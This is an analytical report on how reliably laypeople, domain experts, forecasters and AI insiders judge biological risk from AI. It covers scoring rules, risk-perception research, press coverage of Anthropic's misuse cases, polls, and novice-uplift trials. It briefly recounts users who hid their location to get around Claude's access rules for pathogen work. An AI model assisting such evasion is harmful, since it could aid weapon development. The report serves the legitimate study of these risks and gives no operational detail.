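# How reliable non-experts and domain experts are at judging biological risk from AI

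## What is being judged, who judges it and what makes a judgement reliable

AI-enabled biological risk is how much more likely or severe human-caused biological harm becomes when people have access to AI systems. The concern centres on large language models (LLMs) and biological design tools. LLMs, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, are general AI systems trained on text that can explain scientific work and help users troubleshoot it. Biological design tools are specialised models trained on biological data, which scientists use to predict or design proteins and genomes. Both have major legitimate uses in medicine and research, but governments and AI companies test, monitor and sometimes restrict them in case someone uses them to make a weapon. How far those precautions should go depends on how likely such an attack is and how bad it would be.

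Nobody can look up how large the biological risk from AI is. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet, and that well-informed people still disagree about how worried to be. Officials have to act anyway. In a speech in October 2026, Ken McCallum, head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, called AI's effect on bioweapons "not yet realised" but also the misuse to which he gave the most weight, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. He announced a new centre to assess threats from AI.

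Companies also have to judge biological risk without a record of past attacks to check their judgements against. In May 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, turned on extra safeguards for a new model because its knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear matters kept improving. Studies published in early 2024 by RAND, a research institute, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had found at most a small "uplift", meaning the improvement in people's performance with an AI system over their performance with other tools, usually the internet. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' report of a roundtable of more than 50 experts, describes both the safeguards and the studies. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) recounts five cases, made public by Anthropic in September 2026, of people who concealed which country they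 were in and tried to get Claude to help them make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. These cases are hard to interpret as evidence because legitimate laboratories run similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian.

### Several questions under one name

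David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing." Two people who give very different estimates of "AI biorisk" may have answered different questions, which is worth checking before asking which of them is wrong.

The kind of AI tool being judged matters most. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) separated LLMs from biological design tools, a distinction most later writers use. Without AI, most individuals cannot get hold of biological agents and only a few actors could cause large-scale harm. LLMs might change how many people can do what is already possible, while design tools might change what is possible for people who are already skilled. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable described these effects as lowering barriers and raising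 the ceiling. Evidence about one kind of tool carries over poorly to the other. For example, a laboratory trial in which novices work with a chatbot has little bearing on what a trained team could do with a protein-design model. Design tools also differ from one another, so it makes little sense to be for or against them all. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before.

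Chatbots and biological design tools are also becoming harder to separate. AI agents (LLM-based systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with other software) can already do some of the work of choosing and running biological tools, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body. If this continues, less skilled people may be able to use a chatbot to run tools that used to require a specialist. A judge who assessed chatbots and design tools separately and added up the results would miss this wider access.

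The risk also depends on who does the harm. A lone attacker, an organised group and a state differ in skill, money and patience, and AI would help each with different things. According to Digi24's summary, Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and security at King's College London, regards organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff as the more immediate danger, because AI adds to their existing expertise. McCallum's first worry was about unsophisticated actors. The two views are compatible, but a policy designed for one of these threats may do little about the other. An AI agent that started a weapons project on its own would fall outside the definition above, which concerns harm that people cause. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that any agent has done so.

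People in these arguments also lose track of which models a judgement was about. One participant at the roundtable said that the research shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and used models from 2022. If someone said in 2024 that chatbots added little, that judgement may have been right about the chatbots of 2022 but useless for assessing those of 2026. The reverse mistake is to treat a forecast about future systems as a description of present ones.

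Probability and severity are separate. According to Transformer, the 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and remain the deadliest bioweapon attack in modern US history, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes about attacks that kill millions. A 1-in-100 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths both have an expected toll of ten deaths, but few people would prepare for them in the same way. Forecasters therefore fix a severity threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* sets it at a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. An estimate for this event covers every human cause, with or without AI. The AI-enabled part is the difference between that estimate and what it would be if the AI systems did not exist, which nobody will be able to observe.

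### The judges

A non-expert is anyone who judges the risk without professional training in virology, protein engineering or biosecurity. This includes the public, most journalists and officials, and most AI researchers and executives, whose warnings make up much of the public debate. Domain experts have training in at least one of these fields, and their knowledge differs by field. Virologists know how viruses behave and how often laboratory work on them goes wrong. Protein engineers can assess a computed design before anyone has tested it. Biosecurity specialists study how biological materials and knowledge are misused and what prevents it. Superforecasters, a separate group, are generalists who may know no biology but have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on politics and economics.

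The labels "non-expert" and "domain expert" are less useful than they look, because no profession covers everything that has to go right for the attacker in a large AI-enabled attack. Someone has to want to carry it out, and an AI system has to give them significant help that they could not have got elsewhere. They then have to make the biology work, the police have to miss the plot, and the health system has to fail to contain the result. A virologist is a domain expert on whether the biology would work but a non-expert on how fast AI systems will improve or how terrorists choose their weapons. An AI researcher may know what the next model can do in a test but not whether the test resembles work in a laboratory.

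Expertise in one area of biology doesn't extend far into others. Transformer's writer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction tool, and understood little of the entry. Katelyn Jetelina, who writes the public-health newsletter *Your Local Epidemiologist*, discussed AI insiders' estimates of human extinction in a piece included in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). On whether the estimates were accurate or hype, she wrote "I don't know" and guessed that the truth lay somewhere in the middle. That is a reasonable answer from a health expert, but it would be less reasonable to quote it as the expert view, because the question is mostly outside health.

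Amodei's warning combines claims about AI with claims about people. He argues that powerful AI would give intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people, that there may be many of them, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would sooner or later use it. His position gives him good information about the AI, but how many such people exist is a question about terrorism, and running an AI company doesn't particularly help him answer it. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology makes the sceptical point that having the skills doesn't mean wanting to use them. Transformer supports this by noting that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks are extremely rare. This is evidence that skilled people seldom want to attack, but it only partly answers Amodei.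 He fears people who do want to attack and have so far lacked the skill, and the number of PhDs doesn't show how many of them there are.

The Federation of American Scientists warns that few people understand AI and biology in combination, because both fields move so fast that it is hard to stay at the front of both. Specialists also disagree with each other. Some biosecurity experts think biological weapons are inevitable, others see high barriers to developing them, and others hold a mixture of these views. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* describes a similar split, with heads of AI companies sounding the alarm while quite a few scientists think present measures are enough. The answer a decision-maker gets therefore depends on which experts they ask.

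### What makes a judgement reliable

Reliability has several parts, and a judge can have one without the others. Accuracy is how close a judgement is to what happened. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match the frequency of events, so about a fifth of the events to which a calibrated judge gives a 20% probability happen. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Consistency means that a judge gives much the same answer when asked again with no new information, and that the answers of equally qualified judges don't differ widely.

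Agreement is the easiest of these to check because it doesn't require waiting for an outcome. It is also the weakest sign of reliability, since a person who answers 50% to every question is perfectly consistent but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

For accuracy, forecasters most often use the Brier score, which for one yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a judge gives 70% to the claim that a certain AI system will pass a certain biology test by June. If the system passes, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it fails, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. (Some tournaments use a version that runs from 0 to 2, in which that person gets 0.5, so scores from different studies need a check before anyone compares them.) The Brier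 score is also a "proper" scoring rule, as *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) explains: forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe.

Averaged over many questions, the score rewards both calibration and discrimination. Suppose 20 of 100 questions turn out yes. A judge who answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and scores 0.16. A second judge gives 60% to 25 of the questions, of which 15 come true, and about 7% to the other 75, of which five come true. This judge is just as well calibrated but can also tell likely events from unlikely ones, and scores about 0.11. Only the second judge's answers would help someone decide where to put safeguards.

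Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their scores by choosing easy ones, a problem that *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) had to address before ranking forecasters. Scores from short track records also mostly reflect luck. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows that, with few cases, even a forecaster who knew every true probability could by chance score worse than one who always gave the event's overall frequency.

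### Why one rare event cannot settle it

Risk is hard to judge reliably when there are few past cases. It is harder still for a catastrophic biological attack, because there are no past cases and the probabilities in dispute are tiny. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, in 2028. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

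Waiting is unlikely to settle this. Suppose three judges each give that kind of event a constant yearly probability, p, and ten years pass without one. Under each judge's estimate, the chance of that outcome is (1 − p)¹⁰.

| Yearly forecast | Chance of ten quiet years | Brier score for a quiet year | Brier score for a year with the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 99.95% | 0.0000000025 | 0.9999 |
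| 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 1% | 90.4% | 0.0001 | 0.980 |

All three judges expected a quiet decade and got one. Someone who initially thought the annual forecasts of 0.1% and 1% equally likely to be right should afterwards favour the lower one by only about 52 to 48. Yet a tenfold difference in risk could justify very different policies. Under the 1% forecast, the chance of seeing only quiet years would take about 300 years to fall below one in twenty. The risk would also have to stay the same throughout, which is unrealistic when AI systems change every few months.

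The Brier score makes it slightly harder to assess forecasts of rare disasters, because it depends on the difference between probabilities when the ratio is what matters. A judge who says zero gets a perfect score in every year without a disaster and beats everyone who gave a higher probability. *The problem with the Brier score* gives an example in which the true probability is 10%. A forecast of zero gets a better expected score than a forecast of 25%, although most people would call zero the worse mistake. If a disaster did happen, the odds would shift tenfold in favour of a 1% forecast over a 0.1% forecast, but their Brier scores would differ by less than 0.02. A logarithmic score fixes this by penalising confident misses much more heavily, but no formula can supply the information missing from years without a disaster.

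Seismologists also have difficulty scoring forecasts of rare events, though they have far more data. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) examined whether scores can separate forecasts of events with a probability of about one in a thousand, using simulations with 2,000 to 20,000 forecast cells, each of which could contain an event or not. It recommends working out, before looking at any observations, whether the expected amount of data could tell the competing forecasts apart. Yearly forecasts of biological catastrophe clearly provide too little data for this.

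So researchers test the judges on nearer-term questions that can be checked, such as whether a model will reach a given score by a given date or how many novices will finish a laboratory task. Parry and colleagues also had the same superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predict the result of a laboratory trial that was still running. Organisers call a question a seed question when they know the answer, or soon will, and use it to test the judges.

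A seed question tests a judge only on the part of the problem it resembles. Predicting how well novices will do laboratory work requires some understanding of laboratory skill and of what chatbots can add to it, but no knowledge of whether anyone wants to start an epidemic. A judge who predicts the results of laboratory trials well has earned some trust on that subject, and probably some as a careful forecaster, but may still be guessing about terrorist intent.

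## How people outside virology and protein engineering form their views

Most people with an opinion about AI-enabled biological risk have never worked with a virus, seen a model's test results or answered a seed question. They learn about the subject from news stories, often about AI in general, and few read the documents behind those stories. Comparing the documents with the coverage shows where some of their beliefs come from.

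### What people heard in 2026

The public usually hears test results described as contests between AI systems and human experts. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) states that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about technical laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed this open letter in June. Virologists also have to carry out the procedures, so the claim doesn't imply that a chatbot gives anyone a virologist's skills, though a reader could easily take it that way.

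Announcements of new safeguards are also easy to misread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that tests clearly showed the company's 2025 models were well short of being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance for its newest models, so it added stronger safeguards as a precaution. Someone who hears only that the company has restricted a model's answers on biology will probably conclude that it found the model could help make a weapon, when Anthropic had said only that it could no longer rule this out.

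In the June letter, the signatories asked US legislators to require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their orders and customers. They called the evidence on present-day threats from AI "genuinely mixed" but saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode. They also said that support for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. Their signatures show support for the policy, and someone who thinks AI adds almost nothing to the risk could have signed. One signatory, Sayash Kapoor, co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book sceptical of many claims about AI.

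Press coverage gave AI a larger role. Quartz (2026) described concern about AI's rapid advance as central to the letter's argument. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) presented the letter as chief executives asking for protection from a threat their own technology had helped create. NSCEB (2026), a US commission on emerging biotechnology, said in its newsletter that 69 AI and national security leaders had signed. The signatories also include the Nobel-winning protein designer David Baker, several other life scientists and the heads of DNA-synthesis companies, but readers wouldn't know from the newsletter that people with relevant laboratory expertise had signed.

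Accounts of Anthropic's September report, which contains the five biological cases described earlier, varied even more. Anthropic writes that the people involved are working scientists and says it is not claiming they intended harm. It treats the cases as evidence that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" get around its access rules to do work that could serve good or bad ends. It explicitly says the cases are not evidence that Claude has contributed to imminent biological threats. The company also picked the most notable cases it had, so they can't show how common such use is. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical in one of the five cases, but in another a newer model drafted a complete grant application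 in about an hour.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says scientists used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had not claimed. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* has a similarly strong headline, but the article quotes Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced". Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* also mentions Iran-linked cases in its full headline. Those cases concern surveillance, malware and military reconnaissance, and Anthropic withheld the countries in the biological cases, but readers may conclude from the headline that Iran was behind the biological research. An Associated Press story carried by the radio station WDBO more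 carefully described research that "could have led to" biological weapons, but attributed it to "bad actors". Jetelina's newsletter, which Portside republished, introduced the five cases as people already trying to use AI to do harm.

People also reacted to the report in opposite ways. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before its release and found the examples "chilling". The National (2026) quotes a user of the social network X who dismissed the report as more claims from Anthropic "that cannot be verified". The user has a point, since Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and the biological agents, but that is not a reason to think the claims are false.

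### From a story to a sense of risk

Psychologists have studied how people judge risk from stories like these since the 1970s. Most of their research was on familiar hazards such as car accidents and nuclear power, so applying the results to AI and biology involves some guesswork.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Availability* (1973), proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment, they played people lists of names in which 19 famous people were of one sex and 20 less famous people were of the other. Of the 99 listeners asked which sex had appeared more often, 80 wrongly chose the one with the more famous names.

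In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues found a similar pattern in judgements about real deaths. They asked people, mostly college students, about 41 causes of death in the United States. Some chose the more common of two causes, while others estimated yearly deaths after learning the true figure for one cause. People could broadly tell common causes from rare ones, but they overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. They also overestimated dramatic causes. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. Botulism killed about two Americans a year, but typical estimates were well over a hundred.

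Nobody can recall an AI-enabled biological attack, so people draw on other examples. Ron Theusch, a truck driver interviewed in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), brought up the film *Terminator* when talking about AI. COVID-19 is another obvious source. One expert in Franz and Alexanian's collection of anonymous interviews with biosecurity experts complains that people expect any biological weapon to be as devastating as that pandemic. Familiarity also affects which kind of AI people picture. Kaelber points out that chatbots are the AI most citizens encounter in daily life, although other AI tools matter more for designing biological molecules.

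The lack of examples can also make people too relaxed. Another of Franz and Alexanian's experts says people in synthetic biology and public health rely so heavily on historical precedent that they struggle to imagine new biological risks. This may help explain the two opposite views Kaelber finds in the public debate, that a superhuman AI will invent a virus that ends civilisation, or that designing viruses is so hard that AI adds nothing to what the best humans can do. People can hold either view without knowing much about what current tools do.

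People judge a hazard by how it feels as well as by how easily it comes to mind. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic described a study in which people rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as how new or how controllable each one was. Most of the variation came down to "dread" (how uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal a hazard seemed) and "unknown risk" (how new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show its effects it seemed). The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. DNA technology scored very high on unknown risk. A biological attack planned with AI would presumably score high on both factors, so Slovic's findings imply that people would worry about it even if they thought it unlikely.

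Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Lichtenstein showed in *Rating the Risks* (1979) that people can think something very risky without expecting it to kill many people in an average year. They asked three lay groups and 15 experts to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Two of the lay groups, students and members of the League of Women Voters, ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it 20th. Yet the same two groups gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year. They ranked it first because they feared an exceptionally deadly year. Someone who calls AI-enabled biological attacks "very risky" may therefore mean that an attack would be terrible, and anyone who needs a probability has to ask for it separately.

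People also overestimate how well they understand things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They had Yale students rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. The students rated themselves again after writing a step-by-step explanation, and once more after trying to answer a question that required real understanding, and their ratings fell. Across 12 studies the overconfidence was much greater for explanations than for facts, procedures or stories.

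Someone who knows that chatbots can explain biology and that viruses can kill millions may feel that they understand how a chatbot could lead to mass deaths. Someone who knows that laboratory work is difficult may feel equally sure that it couldn't. Explaining their reasoning step by step would probably make either of them less confident. But in studies, confidence fell most when people explained devices with visible working parts, so it may fall less for viruses.

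In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies and found little support for the claim that experts judge risk differently from lay people, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts and the public also differed in social and demographic characteristics that are linked to how risky people think things are. Another difficulty is that few of the 15 experts in *Rating the Risks*, who came from fields ranging from law to biochemistry, can have specialised in many of the 30 hazards they ranked.

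Rowe and Wright's review is a good reason not to trust a specialist's general sense of riskiness just because they are a specialist. It doesn't affect the findings about causes of death, because Lichtenstein and colleagues compared lay estimates with death statistics, not expert opinion. It also doesn't show that lay people are as accurate as experts, since weak evidence of a difference isn't evidence that there is none. The studies it covers were mostly about how risky whole activities are, and a virologist's training should help much more with a narrow question about virology.

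### Taking someone's word for it

People who can't check a claim themselves have to decide whom to believe. One of Franz and Alexanian's experts says many people stop thinking critically when someone they see as an authority presents a view confidently. This expert also describes "information cascades", in which people repeat an idea from an authoritative source without checking it, and it can go unquestioned for years. A second expert says many people in biosecurity are themselves too deferential. These are practitioners' impressions and don't measure how often this happens.

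A letter from Senator Ossoff's office (2026) to the White House science office shows how a claim can grow as it passes from one authority to another. The senator quotes the June letter's line about eroding knowledge barriers and attributes it to researchers and AI executives. He then adds that AI technology can now develop synthetic nucleic acid that someone could misuse, a claim that was not in the June letter. An official who read both letters might think two sources had reached the same conclusion independently, when one was partly quoting the other.

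In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even so, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

### What the polls measure

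Pollsters mostly ask about AI in general, but one question in Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) mentions biological weapons. Respondents chose between two statements about the legal liability of AI companies. 59% chose the statement that people harmed by "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" from AI should be able to hold the companies liable. 20% chose the statement that Congress should shield the companies from liability for harm they didn't intend, such as when an AI service helps a person make or use "a biological or chemical weapon". The result probably exaggerates support for liability, because only the second statement includes a frightening example. It also doesn't show how likely people think such a weapon is.

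Other polls cover parts of the subject. Quinnipiac and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) compared fear of people misusing AI with fear of AI acting on its own. Politico asked about AI destroying humanity (reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026), as did the magazine The Argument (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Gallup asked about attacks by foreign governments, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). The AI Policy Institute asked about regulation in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). An advocacy group's poll, reported in The Daily Signal's *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared*, covered bioterrorism without AI.

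| Source | Sample | Subject of the question | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Which is more concerning: humans using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents doing so | 52% humans, 33% agents | Worry |
| CBS News | 2,051 US adults, September 2026 | Harm by AI acting on its own, and by people using AI | Most worry about the first, and even more about the second | Worry |
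| The Blaze | 2,064 US adults, September 2026 | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk | Belief |
| Jain | 3,008 registered voters, May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI | 27% call it likely | Belief |
| Semafor | US adults, published October 2025 | Foreign governments using AI to attack the US within 20 years | Nearly 90% call it at least somewhat likely | Belief |
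| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems | 86% want one | Support for a policy |
| The Daily Signal | 800 registered voters, March 2026 | Security threats | Bioterrorism worried people more than Russia or China did | Worry |

The Quinnipiac and CBS results are the most relevant, because AI-enabled biological risk involves people misusing AI. But a respondent who fears misuse may be thinking of scams, cyberattacks or war. None of these results can be used as a public estimate of the risk of a biological attack.

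People's stated beliefs about catastrophe also seem to have little to do with what they treat as important. Jain reports that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. Some may not have meant their answer very seriously. Others may feel, as Theusch told the Los Angeles Times, that there is nothing they can do about it.

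September's alarming news didn't obviously change general attitudes much either. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times. A rise that small could be chance in a sample of that size. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Opinions about biological risk could still have changed more than opinions about AI as a whole.

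*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts about AI and bioweapons. Of these, 70% believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. That figure combines people who think AI already increases the risk with people who only expect it to, and "meaningfully" could describe an increase of almost any size.

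### AI researchers and executives

AI researchers and executives rely much less on the news. They can use models before release, see test results that the public doesn't, and watch how customers use their products. Anthropic argues that companies like it can now see threats that even governments can't. This access helps them judge what a model can do and notice sooner than outsiders when earlier reassurances about AI are out of date.

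People who work on AI see little of what happens in laboratories. In the September cases, Anthropic's investigators could read what users asked and what Claude answered, but they had to infer what materials the users had and how far the work had gone. Most AI researchers have never done laboratory work, so they may underestimate how often experiments fail for reasons that never come up in a chat. They have also watched models pass one test after another, and the availability heuristic would lead them to expect the same of laboratory work. That is a guess about their psychology, but it is a reason to ask an AI researcher which part of a forecast comes from the model's results and which from assumptions about biology.

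Some of them have scientific training. Amodei did his doctoral research in biophysics, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures with AI. Their training makes them better judges of some biological questions than most people in their industry, but neither background includes experience of growing dangerous viruses.

AI companies have financial reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down, so their interests don't show whether their estimates are too high or too low. Sceptics often say that companies exaggerate to make their products sound powerful, and Jetelina's newsletter raised the possibility that recent warnings were hype ahead of a stock market listing. But taking the danger seriously can also lose a company business. Anthropic's stronger safeguards block many questions that legitimate biologists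 want to ask, and those customers can go elsewhere.

The best-known estimates from AI insiders cover the risk from AI as a whole rather than biological risk specifically. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. His estimate includes every way this could happen, such as an AI system acting on its own, and doesn't separate out the risk from people using AI to make a biological weapon.

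## Common errors in judging AI-enabled biological risk

People judging biological risk from AI, rather than AI risk as a whole, have some direct evidence, and many of their mistakes come from misreading it. Some mistakes make the risk look larger than the evidence supports, and others smaller.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin and colleagues reviewed research on LLMs and biological design tools and found it immature, often speculative and weak in its methods. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and they asked for better studies. That was a reasonable view in 2024, but the conclusion about risk is now out of date because newer models have replaced the ones it covered. The evidence has since grown to include comparisons of LLMs with practising virologists and a randomised laboratory trial with 153 people. The criticism of methods still applies.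 In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) found that studies of how much AI helps people do harm, including those by AI companies, had too few participants, lacked control groups or used methods that could not be compared.

### Reading test scores as laboratory ability

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built it with the Center for AI Safety. Each question lists several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they pick out all the true ones. Random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time on a question with five statements, so a low score can still reflect real knowledge. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions matched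 to their expertise. By May 2026, the newest models were scoring 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people with little biology experience could make use of this ability. The 57 novices worked on tasks from eight sets of biology questions and computer exercises, including the VCT. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without LLMs for two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task, either with LLMs or without. With LLMs, novices were 4.16 times as accurate as without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert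 scores. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use LLMs or ask a colleague.

The research group Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, claimed when introducing it that years of studying biology "can, in some cases, be approximated in hours with an LLM". That may be true of answering questions, but the participants did no laboratory work.

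*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the models' safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with goals to reach but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group the samples came from.

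The main result was the share of people who completed all three "core" tasks, which together stand in for the work of producing a virus. The virus in the trial was a harmless one that cannot replicate by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results task by task:

| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
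| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Novices using LLMs that were among the best ever tested on virology did no better overall than novices using a search engine. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because experts write the test questions, in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask an LLM or be able to recognise a wrong answer. Even on a computer-based test, the VCT, novices with LLMs scored 28%, although o3, one of the models they could use, scores 43.8% by itself.

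Participants in the trial also made this error. Over the eight weeks, those without LLMs became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while those with LLMs became less convinced that LLMs were helping. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single LLM.

A common error is to infer what a person can do from what a model can answer. A test score is evidence about the quality of a model's advice, but conclusions about people's skill need a study of people doing the work. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, a co-author of the trial points out that companies used to rely on models scoring below experts to help rule out danger. A low score can still help rule it out, although a high score doesn't show how much a chatbot helps the person using it.

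### Reading "no significant difference" as "no effect"

It would be just as wrong to conclude from the trial that LLMs don't help novices. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four of the 77 with LLMs and five of the 76 without. The success rates of the two groups were 5.2% and 6.6%, a risk ratio of 0.79, which taken literally means that LLMs cut the success rate by about a fifth. If two more people with LLMs had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18, and the trial would have seemed to show that LLMs help. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs could have cut the success rate by about three quarters, left it unchanged or more than doubled it.

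The tasks were too hard for a trial of this size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. Outside experts and forecasters also expected LLMs to help more than they did. Because so few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial would probably have found no significant difference even if LLMs had doubled the odds of success. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

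Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that LLMs make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% chance that LLMs help at all. People with LLMs also got further through the tasks, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

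Growing cells was the only task where the difference between people with and without LLMs came close to statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with LLMs and 62.5% without, which was a statistically significant difference. I would be wary of relying much on this result, because people decide for themselves whether to keep attending, and comparing several tasks gives a fair chance of finding one difference by luck.

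Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing as a better way to read such results. Researchers decide in advance how large an effect would worry them, then check whether the data rule it out. Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold improvement. The upper end of the trial's interval is 2.62, which is good evidence against a fivefold improvement on these tasks but doesn't rule out a doubling. A fair summary is that the chatbots of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, may not have helped at all, and almost certainly didn't transform what they could do.

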